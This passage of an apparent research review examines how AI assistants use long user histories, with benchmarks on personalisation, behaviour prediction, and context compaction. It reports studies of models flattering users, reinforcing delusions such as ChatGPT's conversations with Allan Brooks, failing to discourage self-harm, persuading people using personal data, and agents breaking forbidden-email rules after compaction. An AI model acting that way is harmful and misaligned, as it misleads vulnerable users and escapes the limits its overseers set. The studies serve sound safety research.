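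These results seem to conflict with Zaman and Garimella's, in which an older model correctly inferred the country of 81% of ChatGPT users from their histories. The results probably differ because Zaman and Garimella asked their model directly for the country. In LUCid, a user asks for a reliable mobile carrier, and the model has to recognize without prompting that the answer depends on where the user lives. A model may be able to infer a fact about someone but not use it until a different question or a better prompt calls for it.

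LUCid is also deliberately hard. It surrounds each useful conversation with the most distracting ones available, and a real history would rarely be so distracting. A design assistant's task is easier in one important respect, because when the engineer asks for a new bracket, the conversations that show how she judges brackets are mostly about brackets. Her age or religion would be harder to connect to the request, but Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about audits depends on how she judges designs.

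### How little of the history is enough

A model can do nearly as well with a small, well-chosen part of a history as with all of it. Hayashi and Shin (2026), in *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?*, used 180 questions from the PersonaMem-v2 benchmark. Each came with a history of about 32,000 tokens and four possible responses, one of which suited the user best, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

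They split each history into sentences and ranked them by how similar their embeddings were to that of the user's current request. They kept the top-ranked sentences, up to about 5% of the text, in their original order. For comparison, they had GPT-5.6-terra summarise each history to about the same length without seeing the request. In a final condition, they supplied only the passage that the benchmark's makers had marked as revealing the preference.

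| What the model read | GPT-5.6-terra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| Whole history | 43.3% | 54.4% |
| Retrieved sentences (5%) | 40.6% | 54.4% |
| Summary of similar length | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Marked passage only (1%) | 58.9% | 70.0% |

With only 180 questions, small differences in this table could be due to chance, so the results don't prove that reading 5% of the history is exactly as good as reading all of it. A much larger difference is that both models scored 15.6 points higher when they read only the marked passage than when they read everything, so the other 99% of the history made their answers worse. The similarity search found some of the marked text for only 61% of the questions, so a better search could beat the whole history.

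PersonaMem-v3 shows that notes also reduce how much a model has to read when histories are much longer. GPT-5.5 read about 5,300 tokens per question with notes instead of 417,000 with the full history, and its overall score fell only from 53.4% to 49.4%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher with notes (51.5%) than with the full history (47.7%).

Short records can cause errors too. On Hayashi and Shin's questions in which the user had asked the assistant to forget a preference, retrieval scored 16.7 points lower than the whole history, and summaries scored 33.3 points lower. This happens because a short record can keep the preference but lose the request to forget it. Retrieved facts can also be out of date. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 relied on an expired preference in 51% of the relevant cases when it used Mem0, a commercial memory product that retrieves short facts with their dates,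 compared with 26% when it used its own notes.

These results matter for resets because 5% of a 32,000-token history is about 1,600 tokens, or three of the engineer's short exchanges. Unlike retrieval, a summary doesn't require the service to store the full history. A service could save three pages of notes every evening, clear the engineer's context, and load the notes the next morning. If these results carry over to her work, the assistant would keep most of the useful information in the full history.

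### Failing to find and failing to infer

When a model gives an unsuitable answer, it may have missed the evidence or misread it. Researchers can tell these apart by giving the model only the relevant parts of the history. In LUCid, Okite and colleagues found that Qwen-3.5-27B scored 95.4% when given the relevant fact about the user. It scored 21 points lower when it had to infer the fact from the relevant conversations, and about 27 points lower still when it also had to find those conversations among 200. The gap from inference was widest for religion, where the model scored 100% when given the fact and 42% when given only the relevant conversations.

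Inference is a bigger obstacle when a user changes gradually. In *PRAGMA*, Yu, Koh and colleagues (2026) invented a year of conversations for each of 100 users, about 160,000 tokens per user. Each user changed in two respects at once over the year, so that a model couldn't simply look up the latest remark. The researchers then asked for advice that fitted the direction of the user's changes, and had GPT-5 grade whether each answer explicitly drew on the right evidence.

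GPT-5-mini met this standard for 8% of the questions when it had the whole history, 17% when it had only the relevant conversations, and 86% when it had a summary of the evidence. Giving it only the relevant conversations helped a little, but most of the difficulty lay in working out what they had in common.

The low scores partly reflect strict grading. Yu and colleagues also graded whether the advice was consistent with the user's history, even if it didn't refer to the evidence. By that measure, GPT-5-mini scored 70% with the whole history and 4% without any. The history had shaped most of its answers, but few of them showed how, so an engineer who reads one can't easily tell which of her past messages influenced it.

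GPT-5-mini did far worse when users' questions relied on muddled memories of their own past. Its advice was consistent with the real events 1% of the time when it had the whole history, and only 12% of the time when it had a summary of the evidence. It tended to accept the premise of the question, which is a different problem from not knowing about the user.

The test closest to the engineer's case is *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which simulated users who rejected an assistant's responses and hinted at what was wrong until a response satisfied them. Each preference applied only in a certain context. For example, one researcher wanted classical methods in papers written with one colleague and computational methods in papers written with another. The engineer might likewise insist on low weight for flight parts and never mention it for test rigs.

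Ten models tried to infer the preference that applied to a new request from eight earlier conversations, about 8,000 tokens in total. None exceeded 50% precision (the share of its inferences that were correct) or 65% recall (the share of the real preference that it recovered). The models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which are now far behind the best. The failures can't have come from running out of effective context, because the histories were very short. The models picked the wrong earlier conversations or misread the feedback in the right ones.

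### Does the picture predict the person?

Predicting what a person will do next is a stricter test of a user model than answering questions about them. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, OmniBehavior, built from records of 2.12 million actions by 200 real users of Kuaishou, a large Chinese video platform, over three months. Given a person's past actions and a new situation, a model has to predict whether the person will like a video, how long they will watch it, whether they will buy a product, or what they will write to customer service.

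The best of eleven models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.6 out of 100. Three people with master's degrees in engineering, who could search the same histories, scored 56.1 on a sample of the tasks.

The models had still learned something about the individuals. Chen and colleagues compared predictions made with a user's own history, with no history and with a different user's history. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a case in which the person acted above one in which the person didn't. Random guessing gives 0.5. Qwen3-235B scored 0.67 with the user's own history, 0.52 with none and 0.49 with somebody else's. Nearly all of the model's improvement over guessing therefore came from the user's own record rather than from general knowledge of how people behave on the platform.

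Chen and colleagues increased the context from 16,000 tokens to 128,000 for 66 users with very long histories and saw no steady improvement. The extra history may well have contained useful evidence. They also traced 180 purchases and similar decisions back through the records and found that more than 60% depended on events over three days earlier. One user searched for a brand and bought from it 12 days later, after watching a series of related videos and a live stream. Some of the events picked out in hindsight may have made no difference, but the finding suggests that a daily reset would remove information that a better model could use.

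The models also erred in consistent ways. They overestimated how often users would engage by 40 to 60%, and their simulated customers were more polite than real ones. The simulated users were also much harder to tell apart. Chen and colleagues divided the amount each user's behaviour varied over time by the amount users differed from one another, and found a ratio of about 0.29 for real users and between 0.7 and 0.87 for simulated ones. A design assistant with the same tendencies would expect the engineer to approve more designs than she does, and for the reasons an average engineer would give.

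### How predictable people are

Even a perfect user model would sometimes be wrong. In the earlier example, engineers who avoid welds still accept one welded design in ten. A model with conclusive evidence that an engineer avoids welds will predict that she rejects every welded design, and it will be wrong about 10% of them. More history would help only if it showed what was different about the welded designs she accepts.

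In general, let U be everything about a user that could help, c the situation and y what the user does. The best accuracy that any predictor can reach is

A = E[ max p(y | U, c) ]

where the maximum is over the possible actions y and the average is over users and situations. The gap between a model's score and A comes from missed evidence and bad inferences. The gap between A and 100% comes from the person.

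Nobody knows how predictable users are on the tasks in OmniBehavior. People scored 56.1, but they also overlooked evidence in the long histories and had trouble combining what they found, so their score isn't a ceiling. To estimate predictability, researchers would have to put the same person in the same situation more than once and see how often the response was the same. Without that measurement, we can't tell whether a low score means that a model learned little about its users or that the users are hard to predict.

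Predicting persuasion matters most for Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about manipulation. Park, Park and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, using data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their minds. A model had to predict whether a reply had changed the poster's mind, given the post, the reply and the poster's earlier writing on Reddit.

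In Park and colleagues' system, one model reads the post and writes a search query about something the post leaves out, such as whether the poster values individual freedom over collective benefit. A search program uses the query to find earlier writing by the same person, which another model condenses into a short profile. A final model makes the prediction from the post, the reply and the profile. They trained the profile writer by generating several profiles for each post and rewarding the ones that led to better predictions. They trained the query writer to find the records that had contributed to good profiles.

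With Llama-3.3-70B making the predictions, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.328 without any history, 0.418 with raw records selected by a search, and 0.466 with the trained profile. A profile limited to demographic traits, such as age or occupation, scored 0.384, so those traits were less useful than what the person had written. Records on the same topic as the post were often useless. The helpful information varied with the post and included people's values, emotions and ways of reasoning.

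The improvement is smaller than the F1 scores suggest. AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold between yes and no, rose only from 0.654 to 0.683. With GPT-4o mini, the trained profile raised F1 slightly but lowered AUC. These are old models, and all of them predicted persuasion poorly even at their best. But the study shows that a short profile can be more useful for predicting persuasion than the raw records it was written from, and that developers can train a system to write such profiles without anyone labelling what makes each person change their mind.

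### Weak use of history as a safety limit

If an assistant makes poor use of most of what the engineer told it last month, it might learn less from a long episode than the length suggests. A designer who allows longer episodes for this reason is relying on a weakness of particular models and set-ups, which developers are working hard to remove.

Models differ a great deal in how much a long history improves their scores. When Okite and colleagues gave four models the same 50 conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 2.4 points higher than it did with no history, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 14.5 points higher. In Hayashi and Shin's test, the whole history raised GPT-5.6-terra's score by 23 points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 33. If a designer chooses an episode length because one model gains little from the history, that length could be far too long for another model.

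The software around a model can matter even more. Han and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to read a history 4,000 tokens at a time and update a compact set of notes, following rules that the training process kept revising. The trained system scored 62.0% on the 128,000-token histories where the untrained model had scored 20.7%. Some of this gain may be specific to the benchmark, since the training questions came from it. But on PrefEval, which was not used in training, accuracy on implied preferences also rose, from 25.9% to 69.4%. On PersonaBench, another benchmark not used in training, the gain ranged from 4.5 to 12.5 points, depending on the amount of noise in the test data.

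Newer models also tend to do better. On OmniBehavior, scores rose from 36.9 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 40.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 36.3 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for GPT-5.2. These gains are modest, but both companies have released several models since. On PersonaMem histories of about 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B, tested by Das and colleagues, scored 11 points higher than its predecessor Qwen2.5-7B, tested by Han and colleagues, though the two teams may have set up the test differently.

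Benchmarks also overstate how much a design assistant would forget. Many of their questions depend on something a user revealed once, often indirectly and in a conversation about another subject. The engineer's corrections are frequent, concern the same few kinds of part and usually come right after the design she is correcting. If she checks wall thickness in every housing, almost any ten of her reviews would show the pattern, so the assistant doesn't need to find one particular message. The assistant would find it harder to notice what she never checks, because the evidence is what her reviews leave out, and none of these benchmarks measures how well models learn from such omissions.

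When models improve, they can get more from old text as well as new, because a history that a weak model could hardly use remains in the context or in the company's storage. If the design assistant's maker switches to a better model overnight and keeps the engineer's history, the assistant may know her better in the morning, although she has told it nothing new.

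## What does a model do differently when it knows the user?

By the engineer's fortieth request of the day, the design assistant's context is about 19,600 tokens long and includes facts about her and the assistant's thirty-nine earlier replies. The facts let the model adapt to her. Length alone can make a model follow its instructions less reliably, and a model also tends to repeat the conclusions and style of its earlier replies, whoever the user is. A reset removes all three influences. A developer who only wants to fix the problems caused by length or imitation could instead trim the context and keep all the facts about her.

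### Answers that fit the user

If the engineer mentions once that she works in millimetres, she shouldn't have to mention it again. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) measured the effect of earlier messages by comparing answers to the last message of a conversation with and without them. The answers differed materially in 44.7% of cases. On average, a judge scored answers written with the full conversation at 3.80 out of 4 for satisfaction, and answers written from the last message alone at 3.31. The earlier messages raised the score in 36.2% of cases and lowered it in 6.0%. The judge attributed 26.7% of the differences to a changed recommendation or conclusion, and 10.6% to a change in how well the answer met the user's constraints.

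Much of this benefit doesn't require the whole conversation. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) gave four models different parts of real conversations. Deleting all the earlier messages made the answers much worse. Deleting only the model's replies made the answers slightly worse, and replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often made them better. About 36% of the users' later messages needed no earlier context.

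Knowing the user can also make a model more likely to challenge them. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, asked nine models for personal advice, with and without a short description of an invented user. A judge compared each pair of answers, so 50% would mean the description made no difference. The answers written with a description offered more emotional validation in 65.8% of comparisons, but were more accepting of how the user framed the problem in only 26.8%. However, Kelley and Riedl assigned the descriptions at random, so the user's traits may have been irrelevant to the problem. The more challenging answers were also not necessarily more accurate.

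A record of a user's state can help protect their mental health. *AI Psychosis* (2026) studied conversations in which users' language became more delusional, and found that this trend weakened substantially when the chatbot took into account a running score of that language. A chatbot that forgot the user after every message could score only the latest one.

### Telling users what they want to hear

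The best-documented harm is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested for it with real histories in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 college students asked a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini their everyday questions, each in a single conversation. They sent an average of 90 messages each, and a typical history was about 34,000 tokens, less than two days' worth for the engineer.

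Jain and colleagues then gave five models ten stories adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged all ten original posters to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong. With no context, the models gave such answers between 30% and 73% of the time.

Adding a profile distilled from a student's history raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The full histories contained more information about the students but raised the rate by only 12, 2 and 4 points. One likely reason is that the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer. For Llama 4 Scout, full histories raised the rate by 25 points, while profiles did not change it significantly. Neither changed the rate significantly for GPT 5.1.

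Some of the increase did not depend on information about the students. Jain and colleagues also tested synthetic conversations of the same length that contained no details about any user, and these raised sycophancy by 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. In the two models they checked, a more accurate picture of a student's personality was not associated with more agreement.

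Political slant, by contrast, did depend on what the model knew about the user. The students rated how closely two models' explanations of policy matched their own views. Adding a history made no significant difference on average, but the match was closer when the model could correctly infer the student's politics. When the inference was very accurate, ratings were a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale.

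Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, more cleanly separated the effect of knowing the user from the effect of a longer context. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw agreement, each from the point of view of an invented person, and sent them to 14 models with different material placed before each message. They measured inappropriate agreement, meaning failure to challenge a claim that needed correction. The table compares each condition with sending the message alone.

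| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Profile of the same person | +6.97 |
| Profile of someone else | Little change |
| 32,000 tokens of maths, science and coding | −1.45 |
| 32,000 tokens of personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Same person's profile, then the technical text | +2.42 |
| Same person's profile, then that person's conversation | +3.53 |

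A profile that fitted the user increased agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A longer context alone did not increase it, and neither did someone else's profile. Personal conversation had a smaller effect, which appeared even when the conversation was another person's, so this effect seems to come from the personal tone rather than from facts about the user.

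The profile had its largest effect, 6.97 points, when it came directly before the question. With 32,000 tokens of technical text in between, the effect fell to 3.87 points. This matters for services that clear a user's context every evening and load a summary the next morning. The engineer's first request of the day would come right after her profile, the arrangement that produced the most inappropriate agreement. The test used invented people and messages written to provoke agreement, so the figures measure how sensitive the models are, not how often they flatter real users.

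The effect of knowing the user also depends on the model's role in the conversation. When Kelley and Riedl had models defend a position in a debate, a description of the opponent made the models more open to the opponent's view in 70.4% of comparisons. One model, Qwen3 235B, became more open even when the description gave only demographic facts, but not when the researchers added neutral text instead. When the models judged stories from the Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues also used, the descriptions did not change how they assigned blame. The two studies may disagree because Kelley and Riedl did not tell the models to personalise and invented their users at random, whereas Jain and colleagues' profiles came from real people's histories.

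Kelley and Riedl also ran ten-round debates between two copies of Qwen3 235B. The copy defending a position gave it up more often as the rounds went on. A description of the opponent did not significantly increase how often it gave way, but arguments drawing on the opponent's supposed personal experience did. By analogy, the design assistant might hold firm against "I disagree" and give way to "I've built forty of these and none has cracked". *PersistBench* (2026) lists deference to a user's claimed expertise among the ways stored memories lead to sycophancy.

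### Changing the user's mind

Kumar and Garrabrant worry about manipulation, where influence runs in the other direction and a system uses what it knows about people to change their minds. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of this, in which 820 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. In some debates, the opponent, whether human or AI, received personal information about the participant, such as gender, age and political affiliation. People who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human.

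A rise in odds can sound larger than it is. If 30% of people moved towards a human opponent, for example, 81.7% higher odds would mean that about 44% moved towards GPT-4. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, GPT-4 did not significantly outperform humans when it lacked the personal information, which suggests that personalisation was crucial.

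By contrast, the later and much larger experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that personalisation added little to how far models shifted people's political views. How developers trained and prompted the models mattered more.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The 81.7% figure compares personalised GPT-4 with humans, so it combines the effect of the personal information with any advantage GPT-4 already had. Isolating the effect of the information requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. One version significantly beat humans and the other didn't, but that is weak evidence that the two versions differ, especially with 820 people divided among several conditions. A larger experiment can measure a small difference much more precisely.

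A few demographic facts may also be a poor guide to what will persuade someone. In Park and colleagues' study of Reddit arguments, people's earlier writing helped predict persuasion more than such facts did. A model that starts with no personal data still learns something about the user from what they say. If someone objects to a tax on grounds of fairness, the model can answer that objection without knowing their age.

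Therefore, neither experiment tests the engineer's situation, in which a model has months of evidence about which arguments she accepted. The large experiments are good evidence that a short profile adds little to a model that is already persuasive, but much weaker evidence about what a long record of one person's decisions would add.

### Effects that don't depend on the user

Long contexts can change a model's behaviour even when they contain nothing about the user. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) placed unrelated documents or other people's chats before questions that test emotional understanding. Both substantially lowered the scores of the two models tested, GPT-OSS 20B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier research in which models departed significantly from their standing instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One proposed explanation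 is that the instructions receive less attention as other text accumulates. If the engineer's company tells the assistant to report fatigue life with every design, a reset could make it follow that instruction more reliably, regardless of what it had learned about her.

Longer conversations do not always make a model worse, though. *Drift No More?* (2025) compared models with a reference model over many turns and found that the gap between them did not keep growing. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that long coding sessions changed a model's tone and the preferences it expressed, but the change was already present a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly. Unrelated coding sessions caused similar changes and filler without content did not, so the cause was neither knowledge of a particular user nor the number of tokens. Some models from other companies also wrote far longer answers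 after a session with Claude, which is consistent with them imitating the replies already in the context.

The clearest evidence of such imitation comes from an experiment that changed a single word. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, asked 22 open models pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether chess is a sport and then whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong wrote the first answer for the model, as either "Yes" or "No", and measured the effect on the second:

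κ = ℓ(second answer | first was "Yes") − ℓ(second answer | first was "No")

Here ℓ is the log-odds that the model answers "Yes". If the first answer had no influence, κ would be zero. The two conversations have the same user, questions and length, so any difference must come from the model's own supposed answer. Every model showed such differences. Armstrong removed at least 83% of the effect by erasing a single pattern from the model's internal activity. The second answer shifted towards the first in many question pairs, but away from it in others.

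*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on practical tasks such as coding and maths, in which users revealed their requirements a little at a time. The researchers replayed the users' messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". Across 2,973 conversations and five models, this raised the final score by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

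Replacing the replies also shortens the conversation, so Li and colleagues took a smaller set and repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The gain was 0.068 with the long replacements and 0.069 with the short ones, so the damage came from the content of the replies rather than their length. In 63.7% of 237 conversations that had gone badly, at least one of the single-reply replacements improved the result, although most changed nothing. Rerunning the conversations unchanged would have produced some of those gains, but in a check on one model, editing produced a further gain.

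Huang and colleagues give an example of how such errors spread. A user asked for code that grouped data with one method, and later for code that used a different one. With its earlier reply in context, the model carried over a setting that didn't belong in the new code, causing a bug. It wrote the code correctly without that reply. The design assistant could likewise keep using a wrong load figure from its own first answer, and the engineer might take the repetition for a considered judgement.

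### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT in 2025 show how these effects can combine. Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who lived outside Toronto, had no history of mental illness, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. He talked with ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days, starting on 6 May, according to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026). He came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. ChatGPT encouraged these beliefs in a conversation that ran to more than a million words (Nolan, 2025).

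Brooks sued OpenAI that November, in a group of cases that the company called "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI estimates that about 7 in every 10,000 people who use ChatGPT in a given week may have symptoms of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people, though the estimate doesn't measure how many of them became ill because of ChatGPT.

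The model could not have read the whole conversation at once. A million words is about 1.3 million tokens, or about 63,000 a day for three weeks. If Brooks was using GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model that spring, the window was at most 128,000 tokens. That is less than a tenth of the conversation, or about the last two days. The app may have given the model less than that. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, for example, the model would have read only the last half-day.

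By the third week, then, the model could not have been rereading what Brooks wrote in the first. ChatGPT's saved notes might have preserved some facts, and Brooks and the model could repeat old claims in new messages. According to Longreads, Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, said that chatbots in long conversations can have trouble recognising that they have strayed into absurdity and correcting course. In a conversation like this one, the context window may contain little besides the absurd material.

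A study of similar cases suggests that the chatbot's own recent replies do much to keep a delusion going. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Their statistical model treats each delusional message as a push that makes later delusional messages more likely and then fades. After k more turns, the remaining push is

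β × e^(−λk)

where β is its initial strength and λ is how fast it fades. A user's message pushed the chatbot hard (β = 5.68) but faded quickly (λ = 1.51). The chatbot's own message pushed it less (β = 1.25) but faded slowly (λ = 0.27). After three more replies, the remaining push from the user's message is about 0.06, while the push from the chatbot's own is about 0.56.

A chatbot's replies influence its later ones, and the effects add up because new replies arrive before the influence of old ones has faded. Once Mehta and colleagues counted this build-up, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest of the four kinds they measured, raising the odds of a delusional reply about threefold on average. Each reply's influence lasts only a few turns, so even a fairly small context window would be enough to sustain the process. However, the study was observational, and a chatbot's successive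 replies may also resemble one another because the subject hasn't changed.

A sycophantic chatbot could mislead a user without saying anything false. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who revise their beliefs by the rules of probability while talking to a chatbot that reports only true facts. Limiting the chatbot to true facts reduced spiralling into false beliefs but did not eliminate it, and more users spiralled as the chatbot became more sycophantic.

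Delusions can also make a conversation longer. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), affectionate and romantic themes were associated with extremely long conversations. Researchers therefore can't determine the effect of length just by comparing long conversations with short ones.

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, dealt with this by replaying real conversations from 18 people and varying how many of the earlier messages a new model could read. With 350 extra messages, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of its replies to users who expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%. To separate this effect from imitation, Moore and colleagues fitted the equation

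y = a + b × (N / 100) + c × (p / 0.1)

With the share of the chatbot's earlier replies that already showed the same behaviour held constant, 100 extra messages made delusional replies about 4 percentage points more likely and affectionate or romantic ones about 6 points more likely. The effect on sycophancy was not distinguishable from zero.

Imitation of the same behaviour therefore doesn't explain the whole increase. But the extra messages also contained more about the user, so the equation can't separate the effect of length from the effect of knowing the user. To separate them, researchers would have to replace the earlier messages with equally long ones from someone else, much as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did with invented people. The choice of model mattered more than the extra messages. On the same kind of transcripts, GPT-4o endorsed a delusion in 36.7% of its replies and GPT-5.4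 in 1.2%.

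## When does an episode really end?

After fifty working days of short exchanges, the engineer's history fills a million-token window. The design assistant can continue if the software drops some of the old text or replaces it with something shorter, often with no visible change on her screen. An episode lasts as long as earlier inputs can still affect outputs, so whether this one ends depends on what the software keeps.

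### Dropping the oldest messages

The simplest method is a sliding window, which keeps the newest messages and drops the oldest. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an option in OpenAI's Assistants API that keeps only the last N messages. With a million-token window, each new day of the engineer's exchanges replaces those from fifty working days earlier. The assistant loses a remark she made once in January, but it still has fifty days of her corrections, enough to show any habit that appears every week.

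Keeping only a short window of recent turns loses far more. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, added a standing instruction to the first message of conversations about 100,000 tokens long, then kept only the last five turns. None of the instructions survived. In the same test on real coding tasks whose original descriptions contained such instructions, 17.5% survived. In some of those sessions, the agent had restated the instruction while working.

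Information can outlast the message it came from if the assistant restates it. Suppose the engineer rules out welds on day 1, and on day 40 the assistant writes "bolted flanges, since you avoid welds". Her message drops out of the window after day 50, but the reply stays until about day 90 and may lead the assistant to restate the point before then. A sliding window therefore limits how far back the model can read, but information about her can pass from reply to reply for much longer.

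### Replacing messages with a summary

Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI compact their context by summarising it, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which Claude writes a summary that replaces the older turns. The newest turns can stay word for word, and the software can compact the conversation again when it grows long. An earlier page, Anthropic's *Compaction*, recommended the feature for chats that people keep using "for a long period of time". By default, the feature compacted the conversation at 150,000 tokens, which the engineer would reach in seven and a half days.

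The instructions for the summary partly determine what it keeps about the user. Anthropic's *Context editing* gives the default instructions for a version of summarization that runs in a developer's own software. Under these instructions, the summary should include the state of the task, the decisions so far, the next steps and "User preferences or style requirements". In the accompanying example, a history of nearly 100,000 tokens shrinks to two or three thousand, and the summary still records how the user likes reports laid out.

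OpenAI uses an encrypted item that "carries forward key prior state and reasoning" and isn't meant for people to read, so the engineer couldn't check what it holds about her. In OpenAI's sample code, a user asks for a trip to Kyoto, the software compacts the conversation, and the next message asks which city the trip is to. The new context can also include some old messages unchanged.

According to an earlier version of OpenAI's documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, all the user's messages stayed verbatim and the encrypted item replaced only the assistant's messages, its tool calls and their results. The engineer writes 100 of the 500 tokens in each short exchange, so this kind of compaction could remove almost 80% of her history while keeping all her messages. Fifty days of her own messages take only 200,000 tokens.

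Compaction lets a single run continue far beyond one context window. *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, a guide to that coding model by the consultancy Gend, reports that OpenAI ran the model internally for more than 24 hours at a time and that a session can span millions of tokens. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* (2026) recommends using Codex as a persistent workspace. Jason Liu, the user it describes, has one workstream for messages, follow-ups and meetings, from which an agent could learn a good deal about his working life.

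Each new summary usually builds on the previous one, because rereading the full history is slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that condensing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes. If one summary omits a fact from the engineer's first week, later summaries will therefore usually omit it too, unless she or the assistant brings it up again.

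### How much a summary can hold

Suppose the software cuts the engineer's million tokens to a 2,000-token summary. At four characters per token and roughly one bit per character of English text, the summary can hold about 8,000 bits. That is about 240 times the 33 bits needed to identify one person among eight billion.

If U stands for the facts about her, T for the full text and S for the summary, then

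I(U; S) ≤ I(U; T) and I(U; S) ≤ 8,000 bits

The summary can't contain more information about the engineer than the full text did, and no real summary would reach the maximum of 8,000 bits about her, because most of it describes the work. But if only a tenth describes her, that still leaves 800 characters, enough for about sixteen notes the length of "rejects welded joints; one failed on her last job".

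The summary omits 99.8% of the text, but it may preserve most of what the AI learned about the user, because habits are easy to compress. One sentence can replace the record of forty rejected welds. A list of unrelated items can't be shortened this way. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and told it that later questions would ask only whether a given item was on the list. After compaction, the answers were close to random guesses.

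A summary in the model's own words removes one kind of clue to the engineer's identity, the spelling and phrasing that her verbatim messages would preserve. Paraphrasing made reviewers much harder to identify in Desai and colleagues' test, and a summary should have a similar effect.

### What summaries keep and lose

Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, measured what survives repeated compaction. They generated ten software-development conversations of 50,000 to 65,000 tokens. They summarised each to a sixth of its length, added about 60,000 tokens of new work on the same project, and went through this cycle three times. Qwen2.5-7B then answered questions about the original conversation.

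| Subject of the question | No context | After three compactions | Full conversation | Share of the benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's preferences | 31.8% | 62.0% | 91.1% | 51% |
| Lessons from the model's mistakes | 9.1% | 36.3% | 93.0% | 32% |
| Project facts | 7.7% | 31.5% | 89.3% | 29% |

The last column compares the gain after compaction with the gain from the full conversation, both measured against no context. The model retained preferences best, even after allowing for how often it could guess them. Overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 43.2% after one compaction and to 36.8% after three. Some of the drop may be due to the 60,000 tokens of new text, which can make a small model less accurate, rather than to the summaries.

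Summaries written to record personal facts lose much less about the user. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 12B answered 57% of questions about users correctly when it could retrieve their original messages, 52% when the software stored only key personal facts, and 50% when it stored one sentence per session. The summaries dropped most of the random codes that the researchers had hidden in the histories. The researchers could extract a code in 73% of attempts from the original messages and in 29% from the key facts.

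Summaries also complicate deletion. When the researchers deleted a code from the original messages but left the summaries alone, they could still recover it in about 20% of cases. Rewriting or removing the affected summaries reduced the recovery rate to zero.

Rules often disappear when software compacts a conversation's history. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule during a conversation, such as never to email anyone outside the company. After the agent had done some other work, the software compacted the history, and the user asked for something the rule forbade. Across seven models, agents never broke a rule that was still in context. After compaction, they broke it in 30% of episodes, and two of the models did so in 59%.

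Compaction deleted rules more often than those percentages suggest, because they count only broken rules. Three other models judged 81 of the compacted episodes, and by majority vote the rule was missing from 63. Agents broke the rule in 40% of those 63 episodes and in none of the 18 where it survived. Chen also found that violations rose to 78% after four rounds of compaction. Compaction didn't affect rules in the system message, which holds standing instructions that the software doesn't compact.

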